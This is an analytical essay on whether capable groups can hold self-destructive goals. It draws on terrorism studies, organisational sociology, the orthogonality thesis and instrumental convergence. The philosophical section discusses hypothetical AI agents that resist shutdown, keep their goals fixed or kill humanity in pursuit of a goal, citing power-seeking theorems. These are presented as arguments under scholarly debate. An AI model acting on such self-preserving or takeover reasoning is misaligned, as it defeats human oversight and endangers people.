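# Can capable, organised groups hold self-destructive goals? The evidence and its use in threat models

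## What counts as a self-destructive goal and as a capable group

A group has a self-destructive goal if achieving it would end the group, or if the group pursues it knowing that the attempt will probably destroy the group. Terrorism studies, the sociology of organisations, moral philosophy and the young field of existential risk all bear on whether intelligent, well-funded and well-organised groups can hold such goals. Existential risk research studies events that could end humanity or permanently cripple its prospects.

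Whether capable groups can hold self-destructive goals matters to anyone who plans defences against the misuse of powerful technology. If they can, defenders have to find out which groups hold such goals and what those groups can do. If competence ruled out such goals, any group able to build a terrible weapon would also want to live, so defenders could count on the fear of death to restrain every serious adversary and on incompetence to stop the rest.

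Most terrorists have goals that require humanity to survive, as Torres (2016) pointed out in *Who would destroy the world?*. The Irish Republican Army could not have reclaimed Northern Ireland by wiping out humanity, and the Islamic State could not have ruled the Middle East that way. This argument is sound, but it only rules out the destruction of everyone. A nationalist group needs its nation to survive, but may be ready to die for it. There are also exceptions to the argument. *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023) found that several violent groups had shown an interest in destroying humanity, though their ambitions vastly exceeded their abilities.

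Whether such groups can exist, how common they are and how capable they have been are separate questions that are easy to confuse. One clear case shows that they can exist. To estimate how common they are, a researcher has to include in the count the many groups that never held such a goal. To judge how capable they have been, a researcher has to look at what they built and carried out. A penniless sect of a dozen people that longs for the end of the world is good evidence that a group can hold such a goal, but almost no evidence of how capable such groups are.

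### Goals, capability and threat models

A final goal is something an actor wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps to reach a final goal. For example, a sect may want chemicals to start a war, and want the war to bring about a purified world. The purified world is its final goal, and the chemicals and the war are instrumental goals.

The line is harder to draw in practice. In the encyclopedia article *Organizational Goals*, the sociologist Charles Perrow noted that an observer can treat any end as a means to some further end. One of his examples is the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, an American charity that had worked only on polio and then took up other diseases. The facts fit several accounts of its goal. The charity changed its goal if that goal was to defeat polio, but it changed only its means if the goal was medical research,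 its own survival or its executives' prestige.

A group's capability is its money, expertise, discipline, secrecy and staying power, as distinct from its goals. Kallenborn and Ackerman make a similar distinction. In their scheme, the likelihood of an attack depends on both motivation and capability, and the risk also depends on how vulnerable the target is. Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*, follows the cognitive sciences in defining intelligence as the ability to acquire the means to one's ends, whatever those ends are. These definitions separate ability from goals only conceptually. Capable groups might still never hold self-destructive goals, so the question needs evidence as well as argument.

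A threat model is a written account of who might attack, what they want, what they can do and what they would target. Torres complained that writers on existential risk had described the dangerous tools at length but said little about the people who might use them. To illustrate the gap, Torres imagines one world with many weapons that could wipe out its peaceable, compassionate dominant species, and another with a single such weapon and a population of warmongers. The first world looks more dangerous if we count only weapons, but the second looks more dangerous once we consider the inhabitants. *Who shapes global risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also separates the wish to destroy the world from the capacity to do so, then considers what happens when one actor has both. Researchers have also sought more detail about AI risks, and *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling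 for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) breaks broad classes of catastrophe into step-by-step causal pathways.

### Five meanings of "opposed to self-preservation"

A group can sacrifice its members to win without having a self-destructive goal. Torres describes the deaths of kamikaze pilots and suicide bombers as altruistic sacrifices that aim at the survival of the group. An organisation that uses such attacks can be as committed to its own survival as any other. Its leaders still have something to lose, even though fear of death will not stop the attackers they send.

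A group may also end itself, as the American sect Heaven's Gate did in 1997 when its members killed themselves together. This is the plainest kind of self-destruction, and it need not endanger outsiders.

A different case is the group that accepts ruin rather than yield, which it can do without violence. The Woman's Christian Temperance Union had campaigned for the American ban on alcohol. After that victory turned into defeat, the union could have returned to its older and broader welfare work, but it did not. Perrow, drawing on studies by Joseph Gusfield, concluded that the union appeared to be dying because it valued ideological purity above growth and even above survival. This could happen without anyone in the union wanting it to die.

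Survivor-expecting groups want most people dead, or civilisation ended, but expect a chosen few to live on. According to Kallenborn and Ackerman, the radical environmental group RISE meant to exterminate the human race and then restart it from a few like-minded survivors.

An omnicidal group wants all human beings dead, including its own members. The usual example is the Gaia Liberation Front, whose manifesto describes humankind as a "virus" or "cancer" on the planet.

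Writers use the word "omnicidal" differently. Torres reserves it for the wish that every other human would die, and calls an agent suicidal if it does not value its own survival after the catastrophe, so deliberate extinction requires an agent who is both. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) apply the word to events that kill all or almost all humans, which can include accidents. Torres's sense is the useful one for a threat model because a defender may be able to influence, or at least detect, the wish.

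Survivor-expecting and omnicidal groups can look alike from outside, since both may seek weapons that could kill billions. But a survivor-expecting group plans to live, so evidence that its shelter would fail might in principle make it reconsider, while the same evidence would not sway an omnicidal group. Whether a survivor-expecting group has a self-destructive goal depends on what it believes about its chances. If its members sincerely expect to survive a plan that would kill them, they are mistaken about the world but still want to live.

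The number of people a group kills does not show what kind of goal it has. *Navigating the Complexities of Existential Risk*, an account of a 2023 conference held by the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, describes the killings under Hitler, Stalin and Mao as the largest in history, but says none of the three sought to end all human life. It contrasts them with the leader of the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, who killed far fewer people but hoped for a nuclear war that only a faithful few would survive.

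### Whose goal is it?

A claim about what a group wants may refer to the leader's aim, the members' beliefs or the organisation's conduct, and it may be true of one and false of the others. Such differences are normal. In *Markets, Bureaucracies, and Clans*, Ouchi (1980) shared Herbert Simon's suspicion that people within an organisation rarely have a common understanding of its goals.

An organisation can act on a goal that few of its members hold. Kerr (1995), in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, illustrates this with an example that he admits is simplified. An army's goal is to win, while most soldiers at the front want to get home alive. In the Second World War, American soldiers went home when the war was won, so obeying a dangerous order served both the army's goal and their own. In Vietnam, they went home when their tour of duty ended, whether or not anyone had won,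 so obeying such an order served only the army's goal. Soldiers wanted to get home in both wars, but the rules for going home differed, and Kerr connects that difference with the disobedience in Vietnam.

This bears on an argument that omnicidal groups are rare. Kallenborn and Ackerman consider it almost certain that at least a handful of the world's eight billion people want humanity exterminated. They are reassured that one person can do much less than a group, and that the members of such a group would in most cases all need similar motives. Family loyalty or thrill-seeking may draw a person into ordinary terrorism, but would hardly lead anyone to accept human extinction. That leaves shared ideology as the motive, and few ideologies support exterminating humanity.

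The argument is reasonable, and it probably means that omnicidal groups are much rarer than omnicidal individuals. Its weak point is the premise about similar motives. Soldiers who only want to go home can win a war, and technicians who know only their own task might similarly serve a leader whose purpose they would reject. Secrecy makes this easier, but it is harder in a large project because more people have to understand what they are building.

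### How to tell what a group's goal is

Sociologists distinguish official goals from operative goals. Official goals are the outcomes an organisation says it is trying to achieve. They are typically vague, and *Goals, Strategies & Effectiveness*, a set of UNC course notes, likens them to ideologies. Operative goals are the ends an organisation seeks through its actual procedures. Kerr, who takes the distinction from Perrow, adds that operative goals can be recognised in practice because they specify where the money will come from and which other goals will go unfunded.

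A group's official goals can differ greatly from the goals it pursues in practice. Perrow describes a hospital whose official statements changed only gradually while its policies changed a great deal. It had concentrated on poor Jewish patients but came to serve middle-class Jews and gentiles, and research became more important at the expense of teaching. Someone who read only the official statements would have missed most of these changes. An apocalyptic group's public prophecies are also official goals, so they call for the same caution.

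The best evidence of whether a group's goal is self-destructive is what its leaders said in private, what the group paid for, and what it did when the goal conflicted with its survival.

Private statements are better evidence of intent than public ones because public threats also recruit followers and frighten enemies. A leader has less to gain by exaggerating to confidants, although some leaders boast to everyone, and a private remark is evidence only about the leader. Spending is better evidence about the organisation. A group that puts scarce money and its best people into a weapon has given up other things for it, which shows that the group is serious. But spending doesn't always show what the weapon is for, since the same laboratory might serve extortion, self-defence or extermination.

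The best evidence of what a group puts first is how it acts when its cause conflicts with its survival, but this is also the hardest evidence to find. Perrow remarks that it can be crucial to know what an organisation will give up to survive. He compares the temperance union with the Townsend organisation, an American movement for the interests of older people that was also in decline. The Townsend leaders went along with a change from political action to recreation rather than insist on a purity that would have weakened the organisation further. Both groups had professed a cause beyond their own existence, and only the decline showed which of them put the cause first. Such evidence comes late in a group's life, sometimes too late to help a defender. It can also be misread, because ruin is evidence of a self-destructive goal only if the group foresaw it and carried on, and some groups ruin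 themselves by mistake.

By this standard, the Gaia Liberation Front, the usual example of an omnicidal group, is a weak one. Kallenborn and Ackerman cite only its manifesto as evidence for the group, a public document subtitled "A Modest Proposal". That is also the title of Jonathan Swift's satire about eating the children of the poor, so the manifesto may not be sincere. Even if it is, it isn't evidence that an organised group ever acted on the idea.

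### Aims and ideologies

Two typologies help to sort the groups that threaten others as well as themselves. The first, from Torres (2023), *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, distinguishes four aims: to kill a large part of the human population, to destroy civilisation, to set off global violence or an apocalyptic war, and to cause human extinction. An actor can hold more than one of these aims, though many name only one as their ultimate goal. Torres treats the aims as largely independent of the motives behind them.

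The other typology concerns motives. Kallenborn and Ackerman consider three ideologies the most plausible sources of a shared wish to end the world.

Cathartic utopianism is the belief that the present corrupt world must perish so that a better one can replace it. Versions of it occur at the extremes of most major religions, in new religious movements and in some groups that expect rescue by extraterrestrials. Many adherents believe a select few will survive to rebuild, while others accept that all physical life will end but trust that something immortal will remain. Only the activist strain is dangerous to outsiders, because passive believers are generally content to prepare and wait for an external force to destroy the world.

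Extreme environmentalism holds that humankind, or at least its civilisation, must go so that other animals and the biosphere can flourish.

Strong negative utilitarianism is the extreme form of a moral theory that puts reducing suffering ahead of increasing happiness. It seems to recommend killing everyone, since the dead do not suffer. The philosopher R. N. Smart made this point in 1958 by describing a "benevolent world-exploder", and many philosophers have criticised the view. Kallenborn and Ackerman knew of no violent group that had explicitly adopted it, so this category is currently based on an argument, with no known cases.

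The environmentalist examples support the claim that aims vary independently of motives. RISE wanted a small group of survivors to repopulate the planet. Ted Kaczynski, the American mail bomber known as the Unabomber, wanted industrial civilisation to collapse but did not want human extinction. The Gaia Liberation Front's manifesto, taken at face value, calls for the removal of the whole human species. An analyst who knew only that an actor was an extreme environmentalist could not tell which of these outcomes the actor wanted.

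In all three ideologies, destruction is an instrumental goal. The final goal is a purified world, a thriving biosphere or the end of suffering, and believers think people must die to achieve it. So a goal can be self-destructive even if nobody wants destruction for its own sake. This leaves some room for persuasion, at least in principle, because a believer might come to doubt that the killing would achieve the final goal.

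An actor's final goal also limits the means it would accept. Kallenborn and Ackerman observe that RISE's plan to repopulate the Earth ruled out any method that would leave the planet uninhabitable. Torres reasons similarly that a negative utilitarian would avoid a weapon likely to leave many people alive and in pain, and that someone with Kaczynski's aims would have little use for one that destroyed the natural environment as well as cities.

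## The philosophical argument: can intelligence go with any goal?

The main philosophical argument against the hope that competence rules out self-destructive goals is the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. The name comes from geometry. The two axes of a graph are orthogonal (at right angles), and a point's position on one does not limit its position on the other.

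### From Hume to the orthogonality thesis

The idea behind the thesis goes back to the eighteenth century, when the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* that reason discovers what is true and which means lead to which ends, but cannot move anyone to act without a desire. On this view, reason can fault a desire only if the desire depends on a false belief or leads to means that will not work. Hume wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger, or to choose one's own ruin to spare a stranger some slight unease. He meant that anyone who condemns such preferences has to appeal to something other than a mistake in reasoning, and he was not recommending either choice.

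Nick Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis and gave it its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which is about artificial agents. He uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out the means to an end. An agent can search for the best plan to achieve any end, so this skill does not determine what the agent wants. Knowledge of chemistry, for example, is useful to both poisoners and hospitals.

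Bostrom wrote "more or less" because there are exceptions. A very simple mind may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a clever mind with an urgent wish to be stupid might not stay clever for long. Similarly, a competent group with an urgent wish to die would soon destroy itself, so any self-destructive group that builds real capability must have a goal that allows for delay.

Hume's view can be used to support the thesis, but Bostrom argues that the thesis would hold even if Hume were wrong. Suppose that some beliefs, such as the belief that killing is wrong, can move people to act without any desire. An agent might still have desires strong enough to override those beliefs, or might become very intelligent without ever acquiring them. Both are easy to imagine in human beings.

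### The weak and strong versions

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) pointed out in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* that Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that intelligence and goals "can freely vary", is ambiguous. (An AGI is a machine with general intelligence, and its utility function is a formal statement of its goals.) On the weak version, for more or less any pairing of intelligence and goal, some environment permits it, while on the strong version every environment permits more or less every pairing.

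Miller and colleagues accept the weak version but offer counterexamples to the strong one. In one, a machine would benefit if Alice treated it well, so it promises her a reward for doing so. But once she had treated it well, the machine would gain nothing by keeping its promise. Alice foresees this and treats it badly. The machine would achieve its original goal better if it visibly changed itself to hate breaking promises. A clever machine would see this but a stupid one might not, so the machine's goals would depend on its intelligence.

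How much an agent changes its goals depends on how many other agents it faces and how powerful they are. An agent far more powerful than all the others can keep any goal. One with a few powerful neighbours will probably adjust its goals somewhat. If an agent has many equal rivals and can barely survive, Miller and colleagues expect it to replace almost all of its original goal with one that helps it survive.

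Human groups nearly always live among others more powerful than themselves, so the strong version probably fails for them. A sect that depends on donors, landlords and the tolerance of the police has reasons to become more moderate. But this pressure works only if outsiders can see at least part of what the group wants, which is one of the conditions in the 2020 paper. They cannot reward a group for giving up a goal they do not know about. Secrecy therefore protects an extreme goal, but it also makes recruiting and fundraising harder.

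The weak version is enough to show that a capable group could hold a self-destructive goal. If one could do so in some realistic environment, defenders cannot treat a group's competence as proof that it wants to survive.

### What carries over from machines to groups

The argument does not apply unchanged to people. Bostrom stresses that human minds form a small, tight cluster within the space of all possible minds. He considers even the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill close neighbours in that space, though they seem very different to us. The thesis could therefore be true of possible minds in general even if there are some goals no human could hold. For example, Bostrom describes a machine whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, and it would be hard to find a person with that single goal.

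Bostrom notes that designers could build a machine that places no final value on its own existence, whereas beings with human-like motives often seem to value survival for its own sake. A group also has no single mind, since its leader and members may want different things.

The separation between skill and aim does carry over. Accurate forecasts, careful accounts and a well-run laboratory help a group reach its goal, whatever the goal is, but getting better at these things does not in itself give the group a better goal. Something else in human nature or organised life might still correct the goal, and the main objections to the thesis are proposals about what that could be.

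### Would a clear mind see that destruction is wrong?

Many people feel that anyone truly intelligent would see that killing everybody is wrong, and so would not want to do it. This idea has a long history in philosophy. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, attribute to Immanuel Kant the view that greater rationality brings both better moral insight and a stronger motive to act on it. Hume denied this.

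Bostrom replies by distinguishing intelligence from rationality in a richer sense. He uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pleasures and pains except those on future Tuesdays. This man would choose agony on a future Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but points out that the man could still be excellent at planning. Similarly, an agent might lack the ability to grasp moral truth and still be excellent at working out how to achieve its goals.

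This reply succeeds partly because of how it defines "intelligence", and a critic could insist that the word should include moral insight. The critic would then need another word for the ability to make weapons and evade the police, which is what worries defenders.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, says the objection works only if there is an objective moral truth, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn it, and any such agent that learns it will act on it. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" because philosophers dispute every part of it. He is sceptical of it but doesn't rule it out.

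The third requirement looks especially doubtful for human groups. People often do what they believe to be wrong, which philosophers call weakness of the will. A defender of Kant's view could answer that such people have not fully understood the moral truth. But if that is right, people clever enough to plan a massacre may lack that understanding too, which makes the objection less reassuring.

### Would a clever group think better of its goal?

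Müller and Cannon argue that the word "intelligence" has two meanings in debates about dangerous machines. Instrumental intelligence is the ability to reach a given goal. General intelligence is the broad ability that humans have, including the ability to ask whether a goal is worth pursuing. They illustrate the difference with a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out an order, and a general, who may realise that it is better to lose a battle to win the war. They accept the orthogonality thesis for instrumental intelligence but think it would need substantial new arguments to be credible for general intelligence. Their objection doesn't depend on intelligence leading to moral truth.

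Müller and Cannon illustrate the point with an imagined machine whose goal is to win at the board game Go. Writers who fear such machines suppose it could work out that it can't win if someone switches it off, or even that killing all humans would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can reason this broadly would never think that some things matter more than winning at Go.

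Häggström answers that the machine could consider that thought but would have no reason to accept it. His example is a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which considers whether it should care about preserving ecosystems instead. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is its present goal, so it would choose whichever leads to more paperclips. That will usually mean keeping the goal it has. There are exceptions, such as when a stronger machine offers it a mountain of paperclips to change its goal and threatens to destroy it if it refuses. Häggström also admits that his reasoning is somewhat circular, because it assumes that an agent can have a fixed final goal.

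That assumption is less safe for people than for imagined machines. Müller and Cannon are right that people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the new ones. Häggström does not deny this, but he attributes it to confusion, because most of us do not know exactly what our final goals are, so we try out several and are open to influence from others. He suggests that a heroin addict who robs his mother to buy the drug is among the best human approximations to the machine's single-mindedness.

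This objection therefore has more force against human groups than against machines. Members of a destructive group can have second thoughts, and a long project gives them time to do so. But people do not always revise their goals, and reflection can also lead them to violence. Someone may join a peaceful movement, reflect on its failures and conclude that only violence will work.

Häggström, crediting a suggestion by the researcher Stuart Armstrong, pictures an agent's goal moving through a space of possible goals as the agent reflects, and asks where it could come to rest. It could stop almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, but in only one place if the Moral Realism Tall Order is right. The number of stopping places might also be somewhere in between. That seems the most plausible case for human groups, and the question is then whether any of the stopping places are destructive.

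### The benevolent world-exploder

At least one line of moral reasoning concludes that humanity should be destroyed. R. N. Smart devised the case of the benevolent world-exploder as an objection to negative utilitarianism, in response to the philosopher Karl Popper's proposal to put the relief of suffering first.

Smart imagined a ruler who controls a weapon that can kill the whole human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone now alive will certainly suffer to some extent before dying a natural death, and using the weapon would prevent all of that suffering. If reducing suffering is all that matters, the ruler therefore has a duty to use it. Smart thought this conclusion so plainly wicked that the principle behind it had to be wrong.

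Most critics of negative utilitarianism agree with him and reject the principle. They hold that happiness, love and achievement also count, or that people have a right not to be killed. This is a good reason not to be a negative utilitarian, but it does not show that the ruler reasoned badly. The conclusion follows from the premises, and a person who accepts them could be highly competent in every other respect.

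A more sympathetic reply gives suffering extra weight without making it the only thing that counts. If a unit of suffering mattered ten times as much as a unit of happiness, for example, destruction would be right only when the world contained less than ten times as much happiness as suffering. The case for destruction then depends on a judgement about how good life is, and a sufficiently gloomy person could still accept it.

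One could also aim to minimise the frustration of people's wishes. Nearly everyone wants to go on living, so killing them would frustrate many strong wishes. But it would also prevent all the frustrated wishes of later generations, who could vastly outnumber the people killed.

Other replies are practical. No ruler has such a weapon, and a failed attempt would leave injured and grieving survivors. Even a successful attempt might leave animals to suffer. These are strong reasons for a negative utilitarian to fund hospitals instead, but a better weapon would weaken some of them.

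Counting happiness does not always protect humanity either. Häggström describes a case from Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence*. If the moral truth were that we should produce the greatest possible balance of pleasure over pain, a powerful machine that acted on it would turn as much matter as it could into "hedonium", the arrangement of matter that yields the most pleasure. Human brains are far from ideal for this purpose, so the machine would kill us all. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which almost the whole accessible universe would become hedonium, but the Milky Way would be preserved for humans and animals. Müller and Cannon, who are critical of the orthogonality thesis, also grant that there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, though they don't wish to advocate it.

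So a person can reason carefully from a recognisable moral concern to the conclusion that everyone should die. But the world-exploder is only an example of coherent reasoning, and no known organisation supports that conclusion.

### Do evolved minds have to value survival?

Human intelligence evolved, and evolution favours creatures that survive and reproduce. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) uses this fact to reject the orthogonality thesis as an account of real-world intelligence. He discusses both living organisms and language models, which he thinks absorb human values from their training text. His argument about organisms is directly relevant to human groups.

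Living things must constantly maintain themselves or die. According to Heylighen, natural selection has therefore given them many internal signals that stand in for the threat of death. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. More complex animals have further signals, including fear and attachment, and humans add beliefs and social norms. Knowledge and values evolved together, because an animal learns what it needs to know to survive.

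Heylighen also argues that no mind could work without values of this kind. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 60 turns, which gives around 4 × 10<sup>88</sup> possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. Ordinary life offers even more possibilities. No one can examine them all, so a mind needs values to pick out the few that are relevant. He argues that a mind that served a single goal and ignored everything else would be overwhelmed by the number of possibilities.

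This may be a serious problem for an imagined machine that cares only about paperclips, but it is a much smaller one for a self-destructive group, because its members are ordinary people, guided day to day by hunger, caution and loyalty. The group's doctrine only has to supply the final purpose, and can direct these ordinary motives toward it.

Evolved signals can also mislead. Heylighen acknowledges that an animal may eat a sweet fruit that turns out to be poisonous, and that natural selection removes only creatures that make such mistakes systematically. He adds that humans can consciously choose goals far beyond their present situation. People go on hunger strike and take vows of celibacy, which natural selection could hardly favour as general habits, so an evolved mind can hold a goal that defeats survival.

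Heylighen's argument is more convincing as a reason to think such goals are uncommon. He observes that people have many competing values, which tend to restrain extreme plans. Someone drawn to the idea of a purified world usually also loves particular people who would die in the purification. A group that wants to carry out such a plan has to overcome this resistance in many people at once.

### Why a group that wants to die would protect itself first

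Survival can also matter as a means. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals will share some instrumental goals, because certain things are useful for almost any purpose. Bostrom lists survival among them. Even an agent that places no value on its own existence will often have a reason to preserve it, because it can usually do more to bring about the future it wants if it still exists.

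This also applies to a group that wants to die. Suppose the group needs five years to prepare its final act, and each year there is a 20 per cent chance that the police will break it up. Its chance of lasting five years is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 0.33. If better security cut the yearly risk to 10 per cent, that chance would rise to 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 0.59. Protecting itself during the preparations would therefore nearly double the group's chance of surviving long enough to die as it planned.

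The figures are invented, and real risks vary from year to year, but the calculation shows how much delay a patient group could accept. Even if the security measures doubled the preparation time from five years to ten, the group would have a slightly better chance (0.35) than without them (0.33). It might register as a charity, obey the law in small matters, pay its debts and avoid quarrels with its neighbours.

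Such conduct is therefore weak evidence of a wish to survive. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a group wants to destroy itself. The analyst also expects 95 per cent of groups that want to live, and 80 per cent of self-destructive groups, to behave cautiously. After seeing the group behave cautiously, the analyst should lower the estimate only to about 8.6 per cent.

The group's reason to protect itself also weakens as its preparations advance. The better security raises its chances by 26 percentage points when five years of work remain, by 10 points when one year remains, and by nothing when everything is ready. A group that values its own survival would go on protecting itself after that, whereas a self-destructive group might suddenly stop. So a long record of caution is a poor guide to what the group will do once its preparations are complete. Plans for life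 after the act, such as savings and stores of food, are better evidence that its members expect to live.

Bostrom considers keeping one's final goal intact an even more fundamental instrumental goal than survival. An agent is more likely to achieve a goal if it keeps pursuing it. A destructive group therefore has a reason to guard against changes of heart by isolating members or expelling doubters. For the same reason, one cell could accept its own destruction if it trusted another to finish the work.

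### From "useful" to "will pursue"

The calculation shows that a self-destructive group has a reason to protect itself, but not that it will. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines this gap in arguments that advanced AI will seize power from humanity. He separates three claims that writers often treat as one: that something is useful for many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to cause a catastrophe. Each claim is stronger than the one before and needs its own support.

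Money, for example, would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Destructive groups may have competing values too. A sect that thinks it shameful to hide, or that wants a public martyrdom more than a successful attack, could neglect its own security even though security would help it.

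Thorstad also criticises attempts to prove instrumental convergence mathematically. The best known is a set of theorems that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. Their agent moves between states, each of which carries a reward. They define its power as roughly how much reward it can expect from its current state, averaged over the goals it might have. They then shuffle the rewards among the states. On most shuffles, the agent does better if it keeps more options open. Being shut down leaves it with only one option, so on most shuffles it does better by avoiding shutdown.

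Thorstad replies that avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity, and that we learn little about any actual agent by counting shuffles. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. By the same theorem, most shuffles would now favour entering the network, where the agent might spend its time counting sheep. If the theorem were a good guide to behaviour, we could easily remove the danger by adding such a network. But counting states is a poor guide if a sensible agent would see the network as no different from being shut down.

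Little of this affects the five-year calculation, which assumes only that survival is useful to a group with work still to do. Heylighen objects to instrumental convergence on the grounds that no agent could list and remove every possible obstacle to its goal. This doesn't refute the calculation either, because a group can improve its chances by dealing with a few obvious obstacles, such as informers.

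Thorstad's point about counting also applies to the orthogonality thesis. He prefers helping an old lady across the street to robbing her. One can describe a possible person with the opposite preference, and many more who prefer other crimes. This does not make it likely that Thorstad could easily have become one of them, because upbringing and experience do not produce values at random. Likewise, hardly any real groups may combine great ability with a wish to destroy themselves, even if endless such groups are possible.

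The philosophical argument therefore supports the possibility of a capable group with a self-destructive goal. The idea contains no apparent contradiction, and the objections give reasons to expect resistance to such goals but don't show that resistance always succeeds. The argument can't be used to estimate how often resistance fails, which depends on how people come to hold their goals, how groups recruit and keep members, and which groups last long enough to become dangerous.

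## The organisational argument: why groups tend to preserve themselves

Even if individuals can hold self-destructive goals, organisations may not keep them for long. An organisation has to recruit, pay and coordinate people, and several theorists have argued that this work pushes it towards survival, whatever its founders wanted. But economists who study religion have argued that a group that demands great sacrifices may drive off its half-hearted members and become more competent as a result.

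### How means become ends

In *Political Organizations* (1973), a book about how organisations are maintained, the American political scientist James Q. Wilson argued that leaders' behaviour is best explained by their "efforts to maintain and enhance the organization and their position in it" (quoted in Wikisum's student notes, *Wilson. 1973. Political organizations*). Above all, leaders have to supply rewards, tangible or intangible, that persuade people to join and stay active. A leader who means to destroy the group must still supply these rewards while preparing to do so. Meanwhile the leader enjoys an income, a position and the admiration of followers, all of which would end with the group, so there is always a reason to delay.

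The strength of this pressure depends on why members joined. A leader can soften the goal and still keep members who came for company or a livelihood, but may lose those who came because they believe the world must end. In a group of such believers, the need to keep members therefore favours the extreme goal. One way to keep them without acting on that goal is to maintain the prophecy but postpone its date.

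The sociologist Robert Michels belonged to the German Social Democratic Party, the first socialist party with a million members, from 1902 to 1907, and later studied it. Michels (1966), in *Oligarchy*, an extract from a book he wrote in 1910–11, starts from the premise that a class can't form a collective will without an organisation. An organisation, in turn, needs officials. Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024) criticises his theory but accepts that professional functionaries at least tend to dominate large parties. Workers who became full-time officials typically left the working class and lived more comfortably. The party was their livelihood as well as a means to socialism, so they had more to lose from a confrontation with the state than ordinary members.

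A cell of six people has no paid officials, so this pressure should be weakest in small, poor groups and strongest in large, rich ones. If so, the growth that makes a group capable also gives more of its members a reason to keep it going.

In *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1957), the American sociologist Robert Merton explains how loyal staff can lose sight of a goal. He thought it too easy to blame such changes on self-interest. An organisation needs reliable behaviour, so it instils a strong sense of duty in its staff, often stronger than the work requires, as a margin of safety. The staff then become attached to the rules themselves, and "an instrumental value becomes a terminal value". Merton calls this the displacement of goals. One of his examples is Bernt Balchen, who piloted Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. American officials held that Balchen could not become a citizen because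 the expedition to Antarctica had interrupted his five years of continuous residence.

In a destructive sect, members might similarly come to care more about running the farm or the school than about the catastrophe these were meant to support. But Merton's account allows for replacement goals other than survival. He mentions pickpockets who delight in a difficult theft despite the risk. Shapiro (2008), in *Bureaucracy and Control in Terrorist Organizations*, argues that isolated underground cells often lose touch with their original goals and come to value action for its own sake, as happened in the Italian Red Brigades. Goal displacement can therefore make a group more reckless as well as more cautious.

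### Groups that use up their members

Self-preserving groups can become the most common kind even if no group changes its goal, because the others disappear. A group that sends members to their deaths has to replace them. *Moral Hazard, Discipline, and the Management of Terrorist Organizations* (Shapiro and Siegel, 2012) points out that few people are willing to become terrorists, even in populations that believe deeply in a cause, and that recruiting brings further security risks. Leaders also face a high risk of death or capture, and what they know can disappear with them.

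Violence also makes enemies. In 2005, senior leaders of al-Qaeda in Iraq told a cell in Ramadi to choose its victims more carefully, or local people would start fighting the group in the streets. Other groups weaken themselves by quarrelling. The Movement of the 2nd of June, a small West German group, robbed several banks in 1975 and then split over how to spend the money.

Suppose 100 cautious groups and 100 self-destructive ones start in the same year. If 90 per cent of the cautious groups and 60 per cent of the self-destructive ones survive each year, about 59 cautious groups and eight self-destructive ones will remain after five years. The self-destructive share will have fallen from half to about 12 per cent. These rates are invented, but they illustrate how attrition can remove most self-destructive groups whose plans take many years. Sixty of those groups would still exist after one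 year, however, which is long enough for a simple plan.

### The terrorist's dilemma

A group can try to escape attrition by staying secret, but secrecy makes the group hard to manage. Shapiro's *The terrorist's dilemma* (2013) examines how leaders control their members and whether their methods create weaknesses that governments can exploit. Leaders have to delegate work to people who may steal, disobey or misunderstand. To prevent this they need orders, reports and accounts, any of which can lead the police to the group.

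In the late 1990s, al-Qaeda's military commander, Abu Hafs al-Masri, wrote to the explosives expert Abu Khabab to complain about an expense claim. Abu Hafs had obtained 75,000 rupees for Abu Khabab's family trip to Egypt. Abu Khabab had booked tickets for 40,000, kept the rest and didn't give the accountant the voucher. Shapiro and Siegel found similar paperwork in groups as different as the wartime Polish underground and Aum Shinrikyo.

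Such records can be disastrous for a group if the police capture them. In 1986 French police seized a large cache of documents belonging to the Basque separatist group ETA at a chair factory, and the French and Spanish police used them in a series of damaging raids. The next year, French police caught one of ETA's top leaders carrying a chart of the group's structure.

Shapiro gives three reasons why leaders and operatives often disagree. People who are good at violence tend to want more of it than is politically useful. Operatives in hiding often have different information than their leaders do about the effects of an attack. Life underground also changes how people interpret what they know, usually in favour of more violence. Leaders can't rely on punishment to fix this, because armed followers can threaten them. A former bomb-maker for the Ulster Volunteer Force, a Protestant paramilitary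 group in Northern Ireland, told Shapiro that its leaders left some counterproductive attacks unpunished to keep their members' support.

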